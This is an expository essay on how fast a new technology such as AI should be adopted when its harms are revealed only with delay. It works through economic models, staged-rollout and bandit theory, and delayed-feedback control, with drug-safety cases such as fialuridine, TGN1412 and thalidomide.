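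Gans is replying to an open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of his argument, points out that a pause makes sense only if people learn about the harms during it. Gans considers lost jobs, misinformation and weaker computer security. He leaves out human extinction, which his argument could hardly cover because no one would be left to act on the warning.

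### Learning from use

Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a government chooses a level of use *x*, from 0 for none to 1 for full use. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period. With probability µ the technology is harmful, and then full use also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Partial use scales both down. The government cares a little less about later results, so it multiplies those in the second period by a discount factor δ, slightly below 1.

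A harmful technology can do its damage in the first period without anyone noticing. If the technology is harmful, the government receives a warning at the end of that period with probability *x*, where *x* is the level of use from 0 to 1. Full use therefore always exposes a harmful technology, half use exposes it half the time, and without any use the government learns nothing. If no warning comes, the government lowers its estimate of the probability of harm from µ to µ(1 − *x*)/(1 − µ*x*).

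Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and δ = 0.9. A government that expects to learn nothing should use the technology only if *b* is greater than µ*d*, which means µ below 0.33. Now let µ be 0.35, and suppose the government can withdraw the technology after the first period. Full use then has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05 in the first period. But it also settles the question. With probability 0.65 the technology is safe and the government carries on, and otherwise it stops. In total, full use is worth

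−0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.535.

The government accepts a small expected loss in return for finding out. This is worthwhile as long as

µ ≤ (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*),

which is about 0.49 here. The January 2024 draft of the article prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.90, but that doesn't follow from the draft's own payoffs. At µ = 0.9, full use would lose 1.7 in the first period and earn back only 0.09 on average in the second. So in this example learning from use changes the decision only for values of µ between 0.33 and 0.49. Below 0.33 the government would have used the technology fully anyway.

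When Gans calls adoption reversible, he means that people can stop using the technology, though any damage it did in the first period remains. Adoption of a drug is reversible because doctors can stop prescribing it, even if the injuries to patients are permanent. The government may therefore make an irreversible commitment in the first period even in the reversible case, and it does so deliberately to get a warning of harm.

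Small trials do badly in this model. At µ = 0.35, a trial on 5 per cent of the full scale that ended without a warning would lower the probability of harm only to 0.338. That is still too high for the government to go ahead, so the trial would bring a small loss without changing the government's decision. Using the technology at half scale would be worth 0.245, less than half as much as full use. Both results depend on the assumption that the chance of a warning rises in proportion to use.

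### When adoption cannot be undone

Gans also considers a technology that people cannot give up once they have adopted it. If a warning comes, the government can refuse to expand its use but has to live with what is already in place. As long as the government would expand to full use after hearing nothing, the expected value of choosing *x* is

(*x* + δ)(*b* − µ*d*) + δµ(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The first part is what the government would expect if it used the technology at level *x* in the first period and fully in the second, whether or not it received a warning. The second part is the value of the warning, which is highest when *x* is one half. It is zero when *x* is 0, because the government learns nothing, and when *x* is 1, because the government can't change anything even though it learns everything.

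The best level of use is therefore

*x* = ½ + (*b* − µ*d*) / (2δµ(*d* − *b*)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. At µ = 0.3 it gives 0.59. This is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full use. The draft's printed formula gives 0.77, which again doesn't match its payoffs. A government that could learn nothing would choose full use at µ = 0.3, so here the prospect of learning from use is a reason to slow down.

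The chance to learn from use can still be a reason for a more worried government to go faster. At µ = 0.35, a government that could learn nothing would not adopt at all, but one that learns from use does best at *x* = 0.46. Adoption stops being worthwhile once µ passes about 0.375 (the formula printed in the draft gives 0.42). So when adoption is irreversible, Gans's case for acceleration holds in this example only in the narrow range of µ between 0.33 and 0.375.

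### Learning from time

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) make a different assumption about learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* and reach a more cautious conclusion. Acemoglu, an MIT economist, had also signed the letter asking for a pause. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability µ, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Sectors using it then suffer damage, and each has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

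Acemoglu and Lensman assume that if a disaster is going to happen, it arrives at an average rate of λ a year, however many sectors use the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore makes one less likely, even if no sector has adopted the technology. They defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls this *lab learning*, because it works as if researchers could discover the harm in a laboratory.

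The 2023 working paper gives the rule for adoption as its equation 7. A sector should switch if the yearly damage it would suffer, measured against the quality of the new technology, is below a threshold *L*, where

(*L* − α)/(ρ − *g*<sub>N</sub>) = (α − *Q*<sub>O</sub>/*Q*<sub>N</sub>)/(µλη) − (*Q*<sub>O</sub>/*Q*<sub>N</sub>)/(ρ − *g*<sub>O</sub>).

Here *Q*<sub>O</sub> and *Q*<sub>N</sub> are the qualities of the old and new technologies, *g*<sub>O</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub> are the rates at which they improve, α measures how well the new one suits the sector, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

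To illustrate the rule, suppose α = 1, so that output equals quality, and a sector produces 1 a year with the old technology or 1.5 with the new. Switching adds 0.5 a year. If µ = 0.2, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the chance that a disaster comes in a given year and traps the sector is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if the loss from being trapped is less than 0.5/0.01 = 50.

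Part of that cost is the old output the sector permanently gives up. Growing at 2 per cent and discounted at 5 per cent, this output is worth 1/0.03, or about 33. That leaves about 17 for the net damage, which is the damage minus what the new technology still produces. If the new technology improves by 3 per cent a year, the net damage grows at the same rate, and each unit of it costs 1/0.02 = 50 over the long run. The sector can therefore accept a net damage of a third of a unit a year, or 0.22 of its output of 1.5. The threshold *L* is 1.22, so the sector should switch if the damage would be less than 1.22 times its output.

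If the new technology instead improves by 4.5 per cent a year, each unit of net damage means a loss of 1/0.005 = 200, and the threshold falls to 1.06. A sector that risks damage of 1.1 times its output should therefore adopt the slower-growing technology at once but wait before adopting the faster-growing one.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. The damage rises with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology does more harm to a sector that cannot stop using it. Most of its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

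The comparison above holds the new technology's lead at 1.5, but faster growth also widens that lead, which can favour adoption in the early years. The result also depends on the damage exceeding what the technology produces. The 2024 version adds a proof that when the damage is smaller, faster growth calls for more adoption. If nobody knows which case applies, any chance of large damage is a reason to wait longer.

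Growth in this model is how fast the technology improves, not how fast anyone acts with it. Growth matters because it makes being trapped more harmful, but the chance of being trapped matters more in this example. If the chance that a sector cannot switch back falls from a half to a quarter, the threshold rises from 1.22 to 1.89, a much bigger change than the drop to 1.06.

The threshold also rises as time passes, so more and more sectors should switch. After ten years without a disaster, with the new technology growing at 3 per cent, µ falls from 0.2 to about 0.08 and the threshold reaches about 2.5. In their own example, Acemoglu and Lensman also start with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, but expect it to take twenty years to arrive if it is coming. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.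 They warn that nobody knows the right values. Private firms would adopt sooner because they bear only part of the damage.

### What divides the two models

In Gans's example, the best level of early use depends heavily on where the warning comes from. Suppose a laboratory has an even chance of discovering any harm during the first period, however widely people use the technology. The table gives the best level of first-period use, with *b* = 1, *d* = 3 and δ = 0.9 as before.

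| How the government learns | µ = 0.3, can withdraw | µ = 0.3, cannot withdraw | µ = 0.35, can withdraw | µ = 0.35, cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From use | 1 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.46 |
| From the laboratory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When µ is 0.3 and the government cannot withdraw the technology, the laboratory makes it best to wait. Waiting is worth 0.36 and full use only 0.19, because the laboratory gives the government an even chance of learning of any harm before it commits itself. Without the laboratory, the government has to use the technology on a fairly large scale to learn anything. When µ is 0.35 and the government can withdraw the technology, the laboratory changes the recommendation from full use to none, even though it changes only how the government learns of harm, not its fears or the technology.

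Neither assumption fits every harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs, building materials and other things that behave much the same in a test as in ordinary life, but he thinks they work less well when the result depends on how people react. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it. AI might discourage students at first by making their exams less meaningful and later help them by teaching them individually, so a short test could lead a regulator to block something useful.

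Experts can, however, look for some dangers before release by attacking a system themselves, a practice called *red-teaming* that doesn't require thousands of customers. Gans's assumption seems right for the effects of AI on schools and politics, while Acemoglu and Lensman's seems closer for weaknesses that a skilled tester can find. A single pace for all uses of AI would be too slow for some harms or too fast for others.

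Acemoglu and Lensman allow for the kind of learning Gans describes. In their conclusion, they say that early adoption might help people learn about misuse, though it might also raise the risk, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

### Harm that takes longer to appear

In Gans's model, the warning arrives after one period or not at all. The amount of use, *x*, determines how likely the warning is to arrive, but not how soon. This is a serious limitation for harms that take a long time to appear.

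If the warning takes two periods instead of one, the government has to make its second decision without it, and full use is worthwhile only for µ below 0.33, just as if there were nothing to learn. If the technology is harmful, a government that uses it fully in both periods loses 2 in the first and a discounted 1.8 in the second. With a warning after one period, it would have lost only the first 2.

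Adding a third period makes the warning useful again. At µ = 0.35, the government could use the technology fully in the first period, stop in the second to wait for news, and start again in the third if the news is good. This plan is worth −0.05 + 0.81 × 0.65, or about 0.48. Continuing through the second period is worth slightly less, 0.43, because the government would run the same risk again and learn nothing more. A more optimistic government, at µ = 0.3, would keep using the technology in the second period, since it expects to gain from every period of use.

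Early use can still be worthwhile when harm is slow to appear, because no one can learn about the harm until someone has been exposed. But this reasoning doesn't support continuous acceleration in such cases, since further use after the first exposure increases the possible damage before it provides more information.

An absence of reported harm can also mislead. When a government in Gans's model uses the technology fully and hears of no harm, it concludes that the technology is certainly safe. But if the harm takes two periods to appear, hearing of none after one period is not evidence of safety, and µ should still be 0.35. Wider use makes this mistake worse, because the more people have used a technology without complaint, the safer it seems.

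Acemoglu and Lensman's model has a similar weakness. They assume that a disaster, if there is one, is equally likely to arrive in each year until it does, so even the first quiet year is evidence against it. In the example above, ten quiet years lowered µ from 0.2 to about 0.08. If the harm could not appear for the first twenty years, people would have learned nothing from those ten, µ would still be 0.2, and the rule would give a threshold of about 1.4, not 2.5.

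Their damage also begins only when the disaster arrives, so a sector that uses the technology for ten years and gives it up the day before suffers none. With a drug that injures unborn children, by contrast, the injuries build up during the months when everyone seems well. Waiting longer before adopting such a drug would help only if some people were already taking it and someone was following what happened to them.

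### Gans's preference for small experiments

In a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends starting small. He accepts that the unintended effects of new technologies are often hard to reverse, and gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented both the lead additive for petrol and Freon, a CFC gas. He thinks the same will probably be true of AI, but doesn't think the only choice is between AI and no AI. He wants more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, constant research to catch harms as soon as they appear, and ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

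In Gans's model, being able to withdraw the technology raises its expected value from 0.28 to 0.73 at µ = 0.3. Reducing the damage from 3 to 2 would raise it about as much, even if withdrawal stayed impossible. But Gans notes that this would also make a warning less valuable, so preparing to limit the harm can partly replace learning about it early. He also wants governments to fund several ways of building AI, because by the time a harm appears, the leading approach may be so far ahead that nobody has a workable alternative. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep several technologies available.

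His preference for small experiments fits less well with the model, in which a 5 per cent trial was worse than no trial. Gans suggests the two could be reconciled over many periods, because a low level of use might eventually produce enough observations to justify expanding.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, drop the assumption that learning rises in proportion to use. In their model, a developer first tries an AI system on *n* people and learns about its effects with probability (*n*/κ)<sup>*a*</sup>. Here κ is the number of testers needed to make learning certain, and the exponent *a* is below 1, so the first testers add the most to the chance of learning. If κ is the whole population and *a* is 0.1, a test on 1 per cent of people has a 63 per cent chance of revealing the system's effects.

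Putting that figure into Gans's irreversible example changes the advice. At µ = 0.3, a test at 1 per cent of full scale would be worth about 0.43, compared with 0.28 for the best level of use under his own assumption, because the government gets most of the information while committing itself to very little. Gans's argument therefore favours either fast adoption or a small trial, depending on how quickly the information grows with the number of users, which his model assumes and does not measure.

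Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. If the possible harm is uncertain enough, the regulator requires a limited test, then either approves a wider release or withdraws the system. They expect developers left to themselves to test on too many people, because developers bear only part of the harm and tend to be more optimistic about it. They also quote Altman, who believes the only way to deal with some long-term risks is "to ship product and learn". A restricted release is one way to do that without shipping to everyone. Their example of a limited first release is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks before releasing it more widely.

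Their model is less reassuring about latent harm. It assumes that a system's early effects differ from its later ones only by a random amount that averages zero, so early results neither overstate nor understate the harm on average. But if a harm is slow to appear, early results will nearly always understate it, and a regulator who trusts them will approve too much. The model is also of little use when a release is irreversible. In that case it leaves the future out of the decision, so the regulator either allows or forbids the system, although Gans's example shows that partial use can be better than either.

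Guerreiro and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo on regulators who don't know how firms learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour a limit on the number of users that changes over time. Such a limit would suit latent harms if regulators raised it only after the early users had been exposed long enough for any harm to appear. If regulators raised it just because nobody had complained yet, they would be treating silence as evidence of safety, the same mistake the government makes in Gans's model.

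## How pace, delay and commitment combine

The faster an agent acts and the longer feedback takes to arrive, the more the agent does irreversibly before anyone can stop it. A short formula shows how pace and delay combine. The formula is an illustration with round numbers and does not come from a published study.

### A simple model

Suppose an agent plans to take *N* similar actions at a steady rate of *r* a day. Each action does irreversible harm with probability *p*, and the harm becomes visible *L* days later. People raise the alarm once they have seen *k* cases, and then need *R* days to stop the agent.

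On average, the agent causes *k* cases in its first *k*/*p* actions. If one action in a hundred does harm and it takes five cases to raise the alarm, that is 500 actions. But the fifth case stays hidden for *L* days, and people need another *R* days to respond. The agent keeps working throughout, so by the time it stops it has taken about

*k*/*p* + *r*(*L* + *R*)

actions. Dividing this number by *N* gives the committed share, which cannot be more than 1.

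A faster agent reaches its 500th action sooner, but it doesn't need more actions to cause five cases, so speed has no effect on *k*/*p*. But the number of actions the agent takes during the feedback delay, *r*(*L* + *R*), grows in proportion to its speed. Since the whole plan takes *N*/*r* days, this part of the committed share is the feedback delay divided by the plan's length. If a drug's harm takes nine months to appear, a company that introduces the drug over thirty years will have treated few of its patients by then, while one that introduces it over six months will have treated them all.

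The table shows how many actions the agent commits when *p* = 0.01, *k* = 5, *N* = 100,000 and *R* = 1 day.

| Actions a day | Length of the plan | No latency | 270 days' latency | 20 years' latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 years | 510 (0.5%) | 3,210 (3.2%) | about 73,500 (74%) |
| 100 | 2.7 years | 600 (0.6%) | 27,600 (28%) | 100,000 (100%) |
| 1,000 | 100 days | 1,500 (1.5%) | 100,000 (100%) | 100,000 (100%) |

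When harm is visible at once, speed makes little difference to the share of the plan carried out before the warning. The fastest agent commits three times as many actions as the slowest, but that is still a small part of the plan. When harm takes 270 days to appear, speed almost entirely determines that share. When it takes 20 years, slowing the agent from 1,000 actions a day to 100 spares nobody, because at either speed it finishes the plan long before the first case appears. Only the slowest agent is still working when the warning comes, and it has already done three quarters of the damage.

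Speed accounts for the larger share of the problem once the agent takes more than *k*/*p* actions during the feedback delay. Going faster stops changing that share once the agent can finish the whole plan within the delay. These two thresholds are 500 and 99,500 actions a day without latency, about 2 and 367 a day with 270 days' latency, and about two a month and 14 a day with 20 years' latency. Whether an agent is too fast therefore depends on the feedback delay as well as its speed. A hundred actions a day is slow if feedback takes a day but far too fast if it takes twenty years. Even with no latency, a rate as high as Knight Capital's can be ruinous.

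The model leaves out warnings from other sources, such as a laboratory or another company that may find the harm first. It also requires people to recognise each case when they see it. If the harm looks like a common illness, they may need fifty cases to notice a pattern, and *k*/*p* rises from 500 to 5,000. If only one action in 20,000 does harm, the agent will on average have finished all 100,000 actions by the time it causes the fifth case, however slowly it works and however quickly people react.

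### Faster agents with bigger plans

So far the fast and slow agents have had the same plan, but someone with an agent that works a hundred times faster may well give it a hundred times as much to do. Suppose the fast agent, which takes 1,000 actions a day, plans ten million of them, so that it needs the same 27 years as the slow one. With 270 days' latency, it commits 271,500 actions, or 2.7 per cent of its plan, compared with 3.2 per cent for the slow agent.

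If each harmful action injures one person, the fast agent has injured about 2,700 people and the slow agent 32, even though the fast agent looks slightly safer when judged by the share alone. Speed caused the whole difference, partly by raising the number of actions during the delay and partly by making a plan of that size possible. Comparing two agents therefore requires the number of committed actions as well as the share.

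### The effect of each remedy

Several methods can reduce the damage by changing different parts of the formula. The table gives the committed share for each, with *N* again at 100,000.

| Remedy | 1,000 a day, no latency | 100 a day, 270 days | 1,000 a day, 270 days | 1,000 a day, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 27.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Act at a tenth of the pace | 0.6% | 3.2% | 27.6% | 100% |
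| Cut the latency to a tenth | 1.5% | 3.3% | 28.5% | 100% |
| Raise the alarm at the first case | 1.1% | 27.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Halt the agent instantly | 0.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Make half the actions reversible | 0.8% | 13.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Take 1,500 actions, then wait | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Slower action and earlier detection are almost equally effective when the latency is 270 days, because the formula multiplies pace by delay. A company that finds a blood test to detect an injury nine months before it would otherwise show can therefore gain as much as one that cuts its sales by nine tenths. Cutting sales, however, doesn't require knowing what to test for.

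An instant halt removes two thirds of the damage when the harm appears immediately, but hardly any when the harm takes 270 days to appear.

Reversibility helps at any speed and any latency, because people can still undo a mistake after the warning comes. The table overstates this benefit because it is based on the assumption that a mistake is as easy to undo after twenty years as on the first day, which was not true of the cars in Collingridge's example.

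### Taking a small first step

The last row of the table shows staging. In the simplest case, an agent that works at 1,000 actions a day takes 500 in half a day, then waits 271 days for the results. If five cases appear, it stops, having committed 0.5 per cent of the plan. The slow agent, which takes ten actions a day and never waits, commits 3.2 per cent.

But 500 actions cause five cases only on average, and the chance of at least five is about 56 per cent. Otherwise people see four or fewer, and the agent goes ahead and finishes the plan before the next warning arrives. The committed share is therefore about 44 per cent on average, far worse than the slow agent's. A first stage of 1,500 actions gives a 99.9 per cent chance of at least five cases and commits only 1.5 per cent. People could also keep the stage at 500 and stop after a single case, which would catch the harm more than 99 per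 cent of the time but produce more false alarms.

Small trials work well here because the harm is common enough for a small fraction of the actions to reveal it. They did badly in Gans's model because the chance of a warning rose only in proportion to use.

Drug regulators have to choose a first stage without knowing how common a harm is or how long it takes to appear. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions. It recommends that companies follow 300 to 600 patients for six months and 100 for at least a year, and gives about 1,500 as the expected total number of people who take the drug. Regulators don't expect these trials to provide much information about harms that affect fewer than one patient in a thousand. Even if all 1,500 took the drug for long enough, a one-in-a-thousand harm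 would have a 22 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them.

The time limits are based on evidence that most side effects first occur within a few months. If animal studies or similar drugs suggest a late harm, the company needs more patients or longer trials. This requirement is sensible, but it applies only when there is some reason to suspect the harm in advance.

A stage that is too short can be worse than useless, because it gives people false confidence. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes the trials of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and the first examinations found no sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next study, one patient suddenly fell seriously ill. The researchers stopped the trial, but this could not help patients whose bodies had already taken up the drug. Seven others later developed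 severe liver damage; five died and two survived only with liver transplants. The pilot was suitably small, but it ended about two months too soon to reveal the danger.

### How large the first stage should be

Since the 1930s, mathematicians have studied a closely related problem called the *bandit problem*, after the slot machine. Someone chooses repeatedly between options whose average results they don't know. They learn from every choice, but choosing the worse option gives them worse results on average. Most of the early work assumed that each result arrives before the next choice. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when results arrive only after a group of choices, as in a clinical trial.

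Suppose doctors have *T* patients and two treatments. In the first round they give each treatment to half of *n* patients. In the second they give everyone else whichever treatment did better. They don't know how much the treatments differ, so they want a value of *n* that works tolerably well in the worst case.

If the treatments differ a lot, the doctors lose something for each patient who gets the worse one in the first round, so the loss can be of the order of *n*. If the difference is smaller than about 1/√*n*, the first round is too small to show it reliably. The doctors may then choose wrongly for nearly all *T* patients, at a cost of up to about *T*/√*n*. The two losses balance when *n* = *T*/√*n*, which gives

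*n* = *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

For a million patients, the first round should therefore include about 10,000, or 1 per cent. For the 100,000 actions in the earlier example, the first round should include about 2,150, which is close to the 1,500 that made the alarm almost certain. These figures are only rough because they leave out constant factors.

With three rounds, the first can shrink to about 4,000 of the million patients, and the second should end at about the 95,000th patient. About four rounds are enough to reduce the worst-case loss to the same order as the loss from updating the choice after every patient. Perchet and colleagues also show that rounds of equal size, which are common in medical trials, do badly. With two equal rounds, half a million patients would be in the first.

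*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) shows that choosing the length of each round after seeing the results of the previous one brings essentially no benefit over a good timetable set in advance. For the simpler aim of identifying the best option, Tuynman and Degenne (2025) prove in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* that any method that doesn't waste observations needs at least a certain number of rounds.

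These findings should apply to staging in general, with two reservations. They concern average outcomes, so a policy can do well on average and still cause a rare catastrophe. They also assume that each round's results are complete before the next round starts. The *T*<sup>2/3</sup> rule gives the size of the first round but not how long to wait after it, and that wait still has to cover the whole feedback delay.

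### Whether waiting is just a slower pace

Someone who believes that speed is the danger can object that waiting also slows the agent down. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would finish the plan in 100 days without a first stage. With a first stage and a wait of 271 days, it needs about 371 days, so its average pace falls to 270 actions a day.

The average pace doesn't explain the benefit of staging. Suppose another agent works steadily at 270 actions a day. It also finishes after about 371 days, but with 270 days' latency it commits 74 per cent of the plan before the warning can stop it, compared with 1.5 per cent for the agent that stages its work. With 20 years' latency, both could again finish at the same time, after a little over 20 years, but the steady agent would commit 99 per cent. Staging protects people because the agent takes few actions before the results arrive, whereas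 spreading the same delay evenly over the plan wastes most of it.

Waiting delays the benefit if the actions turn out to be harmless and useful. With 270 days' latency, the steady agent delivers half the benefit in the first six months, while the staged agent delivers almost nothing until the ninth month. On average, the staged agent takes each action more than four months later. Staging is the most effective remedy in the table, but it is also the one people are least likely to use when a harm takes 20 years to appear, because few companies or patients would accept the delay and a competitor might not wait either.

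Each extra round also adds another wait, so the number of rounds matters more than the pace within them. Perchet and colleagues describe a study that measured sexually transmitted infections six months after a treatment. Their method would finish it in a year and a half, while a well-known method that revises its choices more often might need 56 rounds, or 28 years. In their simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 patients and normally distributed results, their method did better with five rounds than the other did with about fifty.

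Software companies can usually wait for feedback because most faults show up quickly. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) describes how Apple's App Store lets developers release an update to a growing share of users over seven days. The paper warns that even short delays add up for companies that release thousands of features a year, and it proposes choosing the size of each stage so that the total risk stays below a set limit. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) similarly proposes expanding a release as fast as a chosen level of risk allows. Both methods let a release expand quickly if its early results are good and keep it small if they are doubtful.

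Staging works only if it covers every action that can do harm. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, already released its software in stages, with automatic checks that could undo a bad version. But its configuration changes, such as new security rules, reached the whole world within seconds. According to InfoQ (2026), faulty settings spread this way across hundreds of data centres and caused widespread failures. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases configuration changes gradually too, monitors their effects and reverses them if something goes wrong.

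The first stage also has to stay small. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) contrasts the releases of GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but someone leaked the model itself 12 days later. Nobody could withdraw it after that, and the remaining planned stages no longer mattered.

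Pace within a stage doesn't matter if the stage ends before any harm could appear. If harm takes 270 days to appear, an agent that takes 1,500 actions in a day and a half and one that takes them over five months both commit all 1,500 before any feedback. Pace does matter if harm appears within minutes. In 2006, researchers in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers in quick succession. Attarwala reports that the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when the sixth received the drug. All six soon had multiple organ failure and needed intensive care. Waiting an hour or two between injections would probably have spared most of them and would have delayed the trial by less than a day.

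### Actions already in the pipeline

Clinical trials give a real example of *r*(*L* + *R*). In a *multi-stage trial*, researchers look at the results partway through and drop treatments that aren't working. Patients recruited while the researchers wait for those results are called *pipeline patients*, and they join before the decision is made, so they can't benefit from it. *Impact of Endpoint Delay on the Efficiency of Multi Arm Multi Stage Trials* (Mukherjee and Wason, 2025) calculates their number under steady recruitment as the recruitment rate times the delay, up to the maximum the trial still needs.

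In one of their examples, a trial of three treatments and a control group plans to recruit 800 patients in two years. The first check comes after 200 patients, but each patient's result takes a year. By the time those results are in, the trial has recruited another 400. If two of the treatments then fail, the trial has recruited 600 patients when 400 would have been enough.

TAILoR was a British trial of a drug against insulin resistance in people with HIV. It recruited 379 patients in 29 months and measured the outcome after about six, which meant roughly 78 pipeline patients, who had been recruited but whose outcomes were not yet known. If it had recruited the same number in 24 months, there would have been 95. The drug, the delay and the total number of patients would have been the same, so the extra 17 would have come from faster recruitment alone.

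Mukherjee and Wason find that a multi-stage trial typically loses more than half of its expected saving in patients once the delay exceeds a third of the total recruitment time. The ratio of delay to recruitment time also determines the committed share in the simple model, although Mukherjee and Wason mainly measure how many patients a trial needs, not how many it harms, and a patient in the pipeline may come to no harm.

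The obvious remedy is to stop recruiting while results are pending. *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses* discusses designs in which researchers pause recruitment and may reopen the trial when the missing results arrive. Pausing is another form of staging, and it takes extra time.

Recent theory supports the same general picture. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) studies bandit problems in which choosing one option also reveals something about the others. When the delay doesn't depend on how bad the result is, it adds a separate amount to the reward ordinarily lost while learning. This extra loss grows with the average delay if delays are random, and with the largest number of results outstanding at any one time if they follow no pattern.

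These delays are counted in choices, not days. A 270-day delay is 2,700 choices for someone who makes ten a day and 270,000 for someone who makes a thousand. So the theory includes a loss from learning, which doesn't depend on speed, and a loss from delay, which does. This is much like the simple model, but the resemblance is partial because the learner in these problems never has to stop and can always switch to a better option.

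Schlisselberg and colleagues also consider delays that depend on the result, a case closer to that of a hidden harm. If bad results take longer to arrive than good ones, an option looks better than it is until the bad ones come in. The extra loss can then be √*n* times as large, where *n* is the number of features that describe each option. With 100 features, it can be about ten times as large.

The loss caused by delayed feedback can grow more slowly than the delay itself. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) studies repeated choices among options, where similar options give similar results. If an opponent can choose the results, the extra loss grows with the square root of the total delay, so quadrupling the total delay doubles the extra loss.

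Staging and delay are closely related mathematically. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) treats everything that happens within a round as feedback delayed until the end of the round. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) turns a method for delayed feedback into one that works in rounds. An agent that updates its plans once a month is in much the same position as one that receives reports up to a month late.

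### Correcting a course on old information

When something goes wrong, people often want to keep the agent running and correct it rather than stop it. Delay then causes another kind of trouble.

Suppose a warehouse holds too much stock, and an agent reduces it a little each day in proportion to the excess it sees. If its figures are a month old, the agent will still see an excess for a month after the stock is back to normal, so it will keep cutting and the stock will fall too low. When the figures show the shortage, the agent will buy too much, and the stock will overshoot again.

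Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems, has a simple equation for this. If *u* is the error, *K* the strength of the correction and τ the age of the information, the error changes at the rate

d*u*/d*t* = −*K* *u*(*t* − τ).

The error dies away only if *K*τ is below π/2 (about 1.57), the exact limit given in *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016). At the limit, the error swings up and down without growing or shrinking, and each correction comes a quarter of a cycle late.

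Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes how the error behaves as the delay τ changes, for *K* = 1. In terms of *K*τ, the error shrinks smoothly when the product is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. Above 1.57, the swings keep growing, and the corrections do more harm than leaving the error alone.

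If the warehouse agent corrects 10 per cent of the visible excess per day and its figures are three days old, *K*τ is 0.3 and the stock settles without overshooting. If the figures are a month old, *K*τ is 3 and the stock swings more and more widely. With month-old figures, the agent would have to correct less than about 5 per cent a day for the swings to die out, and no more than about 1.2 per cent to avoid any overshoot.

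Speed again matters only together with delay. An agent that corrects ten times as fast has ten times the *K*, which can make a stable system unstable. If its information also arrives in a tenth of the time, *K*τ is unchanged and the system is as stable as before.

The same limit can apply to the people who supervise agents. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models an institution that punishes unwanted behaviour based on old observations. Agents take advantage when punishment is low and have changed their behaviour by the time the institution responds. Near the balance point, the model reduces to the equation above, with the same limit of π/2. The limit is easier to cross if the institution switches from tolerance to punishment over a small change in behaviour.

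Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network. Some followed a fixed policy, some reacted at once to the current level of punishment, and some learned from the punishments they had received. The agents that reacted at once were completely stable when the institution had no delay. With delays of eight steps or more, their unwanted behaviour became unstable in 96 per cent of runs, though it swung back and forth instead of growing without limit. The agents with a fixed policy were never unstable. The agents that learned were unstable in 66 per cent of runs at a delay of 20 steps, but they were often unstable even without a delay, so the delay can't account for all of their instability.

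This is one researcher's simulation of very simple agents, and it can't show how real AI systems would behave under real regulators. But it gives a reason to doubt that a faster and stronger response is always the best answer to fast agents. A supervisor with old information may have to wait for newer information before making strong corrections.

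## What slow-revealing disasters made by experts show

Competent doctors and chemists, working at an ordinary human pace, introduced thalidomide, the pregnancy drug diethylstilbestrol (DES), chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and leaded petrol. All four did serious harm that people could not see at first, so they can help show how much damage a delay in noticing harm can do without unusual speed.

The four cases support different conclusions. The cancers that DES caused stayed hidden for about twenty years. Leaded petrol is Wentworth's example of slow harm, but a Yale physiologist described the danger in 1925, when hardly anyone had used the fuel. Americans then went on burning it for seventy years.

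### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Customers could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for sleeplessness or morning sickness. Companies eventually sold it in more than 40 countries. By the usual estimate it injured more than 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy.

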